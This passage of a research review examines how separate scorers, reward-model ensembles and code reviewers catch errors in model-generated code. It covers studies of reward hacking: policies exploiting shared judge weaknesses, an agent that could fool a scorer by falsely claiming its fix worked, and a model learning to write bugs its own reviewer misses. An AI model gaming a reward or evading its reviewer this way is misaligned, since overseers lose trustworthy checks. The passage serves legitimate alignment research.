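The evidence from code is similar. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 23 models in five agent systems implemented the same task in three programming languages. Their failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bugs that recurred across implementations. But a majority vote among three programs was more reliable on average than a single program, so even partly independent attempts were useful.

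*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports mixed results for panels of models that review each other's code. The panels reduced security vulnerabilities by up to 50%, but many models overlooked the same ones, such as unsafe redirects to other websites. After approving a program, reviewers also tended to miss vulnerabilities that the generator reintroduced in later rounds.

A model's tests can lose their independence if it reads the program before writing them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often expect the faulty behaviour. Fault detection was only 14%, significantly lower than for tests the model wrote independently. In the example of finding the second-largest number, a model that had read program B might write a test expecting 5 for [3, 5, 5]. Writing the tests from the task description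 alone avoids this problem, but not the mistakes a model would make either way.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests missed far more bugs in programs written by people than in programs written by models. This is partly reassuring for a reranker that only sees model-written programs, because the tests target typical model mistakes. But they may miss more bugs if reinforcement learning leads the generator to make unusual mistakes.

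### Running the code and reading it

The strongest case for a second scorer comes from *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Their 32-billion-parameter coding agent resolved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one patch was correct for 64.4% of them. The team then compared three ways of choosing a patch.

An execution-based scorer tested each patch with the project's existing tests and with new tests from a separate testing agent. It kept the patches that did best on the existing tests, then ranked them by the number of new tests they passed. An execution-free scorer with 14 billion parameters took the issue, the patch and the full record of the agent's work as input, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The third method combined the two scorers.

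| Choice among 26 patches | Issues resolved | Share of issues with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-based | 43.7% | 68% |
| Execution-free | 42.8% | 66% |
| Combined | 51.0% | 79% |

The combination resolved about 36 more of the 500 issues than the better of the two scorers, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. Even if the combination and that scorer had different results on a fifth of the issues, the gain would be more than three standard errors.

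The combined method shortlists the patches with the highest execution-free scores, then adds each patch's estimated probability to the number of new tests it passes. Since the number of tests is an integer and the probability lies between 0 and 1, the probability only affects the ranking of patches that pass the same number of tests.

Each scorer compensates for a weakness in the other. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests could distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Ties were therefore common, and the execution-free scorer could break them. Occasionally a test passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. The shortlist limits the damage from such tests, and removing it lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%.

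More than half the improvement came from tests the projects already had. Adding only these to the execution-free scorer raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and the testing agent's new tests added another 3.6 points. These existing tests provide information that neither scorer could get from its training, and someone with a new programming problem would not have them.

The agent, the testing agent and the execution-free scorer all started from Qwen's coding models, so a shared origin didn't stop the two scorers from complementing each other when one could run the code. This is consistent with the evidence on judges, which all worked from the same text.

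None of this shows how the scorers would do after reinforcement learning, because the agent had learned by imitating 3,321 successful attempts by a Claude model. It had never trained against either scorer, so its training had not rewarded patches that exploit their weaknesses.

The execution-free scorer's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it could read only the patch, so it relied heavily on the record of the agent's work. When it rated one wrong patch as correct, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent wrote that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. An agent trained on this scorer's ratings could learn to exploit this by making such claims more often. The claims wouldn't change the test results, so a combined score might be harder to exploit, but the paper doesn't test this.

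### After training against the reward model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models for chat replies and summaries still make different mistakes once a policy has trained against one of them. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

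But the reward models often disagreed about the best answer. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest picked the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained model and 40% if they did not. When one of them chose the best of 64, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than a random summary. This increase was 89% as large when measured by reward models from the same pretrained model, and 76% as large when measured by the others. By this measure, about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to one reward model or to those sharing its pretrained model.

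Reward models disagreed more as PPO went on, especially when the drift penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. This supports using a separate reranker, because when the policy adapts to one reward model's peculiarities, another can sometimes give the resulting bad answers low scores.

The team also combined five reward models into an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. They then used a larger reward model to compare the summary selected from 64 candidates with one from the starting policy. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

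Using the ensemble as the training reward reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the referee's score by 1.33 when a single model supplied the reward, and by 0.47 when the reward was the average of five separately pretrained models.

Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five:

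- Chat replies turned into lists. About half of them had this format after training, compared with 8% of the answers in the training data.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

A reranker from the same group would have accepted these answers too. The team attributes this to the reward models all extrapolating in the same way when answers are far from their training data. The members of an ensemble then agree even though they are all wrong.

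When used as a referee, the larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the others, detected less overoptimisation than a general language model not trained on them. This suggests that a retrained scorer may still have most of the old scorer's weaknesses if it keeps the old training pairs and starts from the same base model. RewardRanker's new pairs can correct the specific errors they contain, but they are unlikely to change much else in the scorer.

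These reward models are small and old, but newer judges can also share exploits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small Qwen3 judges and evaluated the results with a separate, much larger model. The larger judge's scores revealed severe reward hacking when the training judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, but rose along with the training judges' scores when those judges reasoned first.

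Not all of that rise was real improvement. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies had learned outputs that the larger judge also wrongly scored highly, and they won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing benchmark. So the larger judge caught the cruder exploits but rewarded the more sophisticated ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics, where errors that a policy learned against one judge also passed judges from other model families.

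Even a reranker that shares no weakness with the reward model may do worse after training, because the programs it judges no longer contain the obvious mistakes. The best judge in *Aletheia*, for example, did much worse on near-correct programs than on easy lists. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generators it judged got stronger. A 20% false acceptance rate measured before training could therefore greatly underestimate the rate afterwards.

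No experiment described here trains a code generator against one learned scorer and then counts how many of the resulting errors a separate scorer catches. Such an experiment would require little beyond the existing RewardRanker setup, since its tests could identify the wrong programs.

### Whether any correct programs remain

Even a perfect reranker can choose a correct program only if the samples include one. In the earlier worked example of training on the flawed scores for A and B, a drift penalty of β = 0.2 left A at 35% of the policy's output. Ten samples from that policy include at least one A about 99% of the time, so a reranker that scored A above B could undo almost all of the damage. At β = 0.1, only 1% of the output was A, and ten samples would include at least one A about 10% of the time. So how much a separate reranker can help depends on when training stops.

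Coverage can also fall when the reward is accurate, because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counted the mathematics questions a model solved at any point during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number solved by drawing the same number of samples from the model before reinforcement learning. The model in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total.

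After GRPO training, the model gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than it had before. This is surprising because the correctness reward produces no update when all the answers to a question are wrong. Training the model to concentrate on the right answer to some questions had reduced the variety of its guesses on others.

To counter this, Song and colleagues added a bonus for rare answers. In one version, an answer that has appeared N times for a question receives

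$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} - b_0$$

on top of its usual reward. With b₀ = 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three appearances and negative after the fourth. Another version penalises repeated answers within a batch. Both did better than ordinary GRPO on nearly all of the team's measures. For code, someone would have to define when two programs count as the same answer, perhaps by comparing their outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

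In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most of the loss of diversity came late in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

If a problem has success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

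$$k(1 - p)^{k-1}.$$

Suppose the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, so its chance of success on each attempt is about 1/8. Its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, and further training on the problem can barely raise it. That training still makes the model's solutions less varied, which can lower coverage on other problems. Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on the difficult benchmarks.

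With ten candidates to rerank, however, making correct answers more likely is still worthwhile, because pass@10 is only 74% at p = 1/8. The team's results also show little loss for small batches of samples. GRPO lowered pass@8 from 88.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and raised it from 20.9% to 22.6% on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. It lowered pass@256 by 3.2 points on MATH-500 and 6.6 points on the AIME problems.

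Training left less for a reranker to add. On MATH-500, the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 shrank from 23.7 points to 9.1, mainly because single answers improved. A separate reranker might therefore catch a large share of the remaining errors but raise the final score by only a few points.

Stopping training early preserves more variety among samples but makes single answers less accurate. On the MinervaMath benchmark, stopping one of the team's training methods after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the untrained model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. Anyone choosing among hundreds of samples should probably stop earlier than someone using only one. Both studies used mathematics, so the size of the effect on code is uncertain.

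### When one model writes and reviews the code

A team with a good reranker may want to train the generator on its scores, but the generator can then learn to exploit the reranker too. This can happen even without PPO, because fine-tuning the generator on best-of-n winners teaches it to write what the reranker prefers.

OpenAI deliberately keeps the two roles apart in Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, and comments on possible bugs. The reviewer can explore the whole project and run code. It judges one change, while a reranker chooses among several, but it has the same risk of sharing the generator's weaknesses.

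One reason for the separation is that false alarms have different costs. During training, OpenAI wants its automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and some false alarms are acceptable. The checks can also use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to work with incomplete instructions, and developers will ignore it if too many comments are wrong. The team wants each comment to have a high value of

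$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where the C terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking it, and the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves ten minutes, checking any comment takes two, and a false alarm wastes another three. Commenting is then worthwhile only if the reviewer is more than about 38% sure. During training nobody has to read the comments, so a lower threshold makes sense. SWE-RM's finding that two equally good rerankers can differ sharply as rewards also supports separate designs.

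The other reason is overoptimisation. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too strongly on the reviewer's signal could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that makes later reviews worse. They therefore train the reviewer as a separate task.

The generator and the reviewer are the same model, so the reviewer isn't independent even though the roles are separate. The results from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* suggest this is the least favorable arrangement. OpenAI acknowledges it has no clean, direct way to measure whether the model has learned to avoid its own checks, so it compares reviews of Codex's code with reviews of human code.

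The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. The team concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code and that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

These rates are poor evidence about shared mistakes because they measure how often a comment leads to a change, and a bug that the reviewer overlooks produces no comment. Suppose Codex's code contains 100 bugs and the reviewer flags 50, along with some false alarms. If the model then learned to write bugs that its own reviews miss, the reviewer might flag only 25, with half as many false alarms, and authors could still act on 46% of the comments.

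The reviewer would comment less often in that case, but it would also comment less often if Codex wrote better code. People may also give Codex different kinds of tasks, so the two groups of pull requests may differ in more than their author. Authors often use Codex to respond to comments, so even the decision to change the code may not be fully independent of the model.

A more direct test used bugs that people had already confirmed. At every computing budget, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in Codex's code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The model may have some of the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it, or bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find. The test can't measure these blind spots directly because the confirmed bugs came from comments by an earlier OpenAI review model, so the test set excludes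 any bugs that model also missed.
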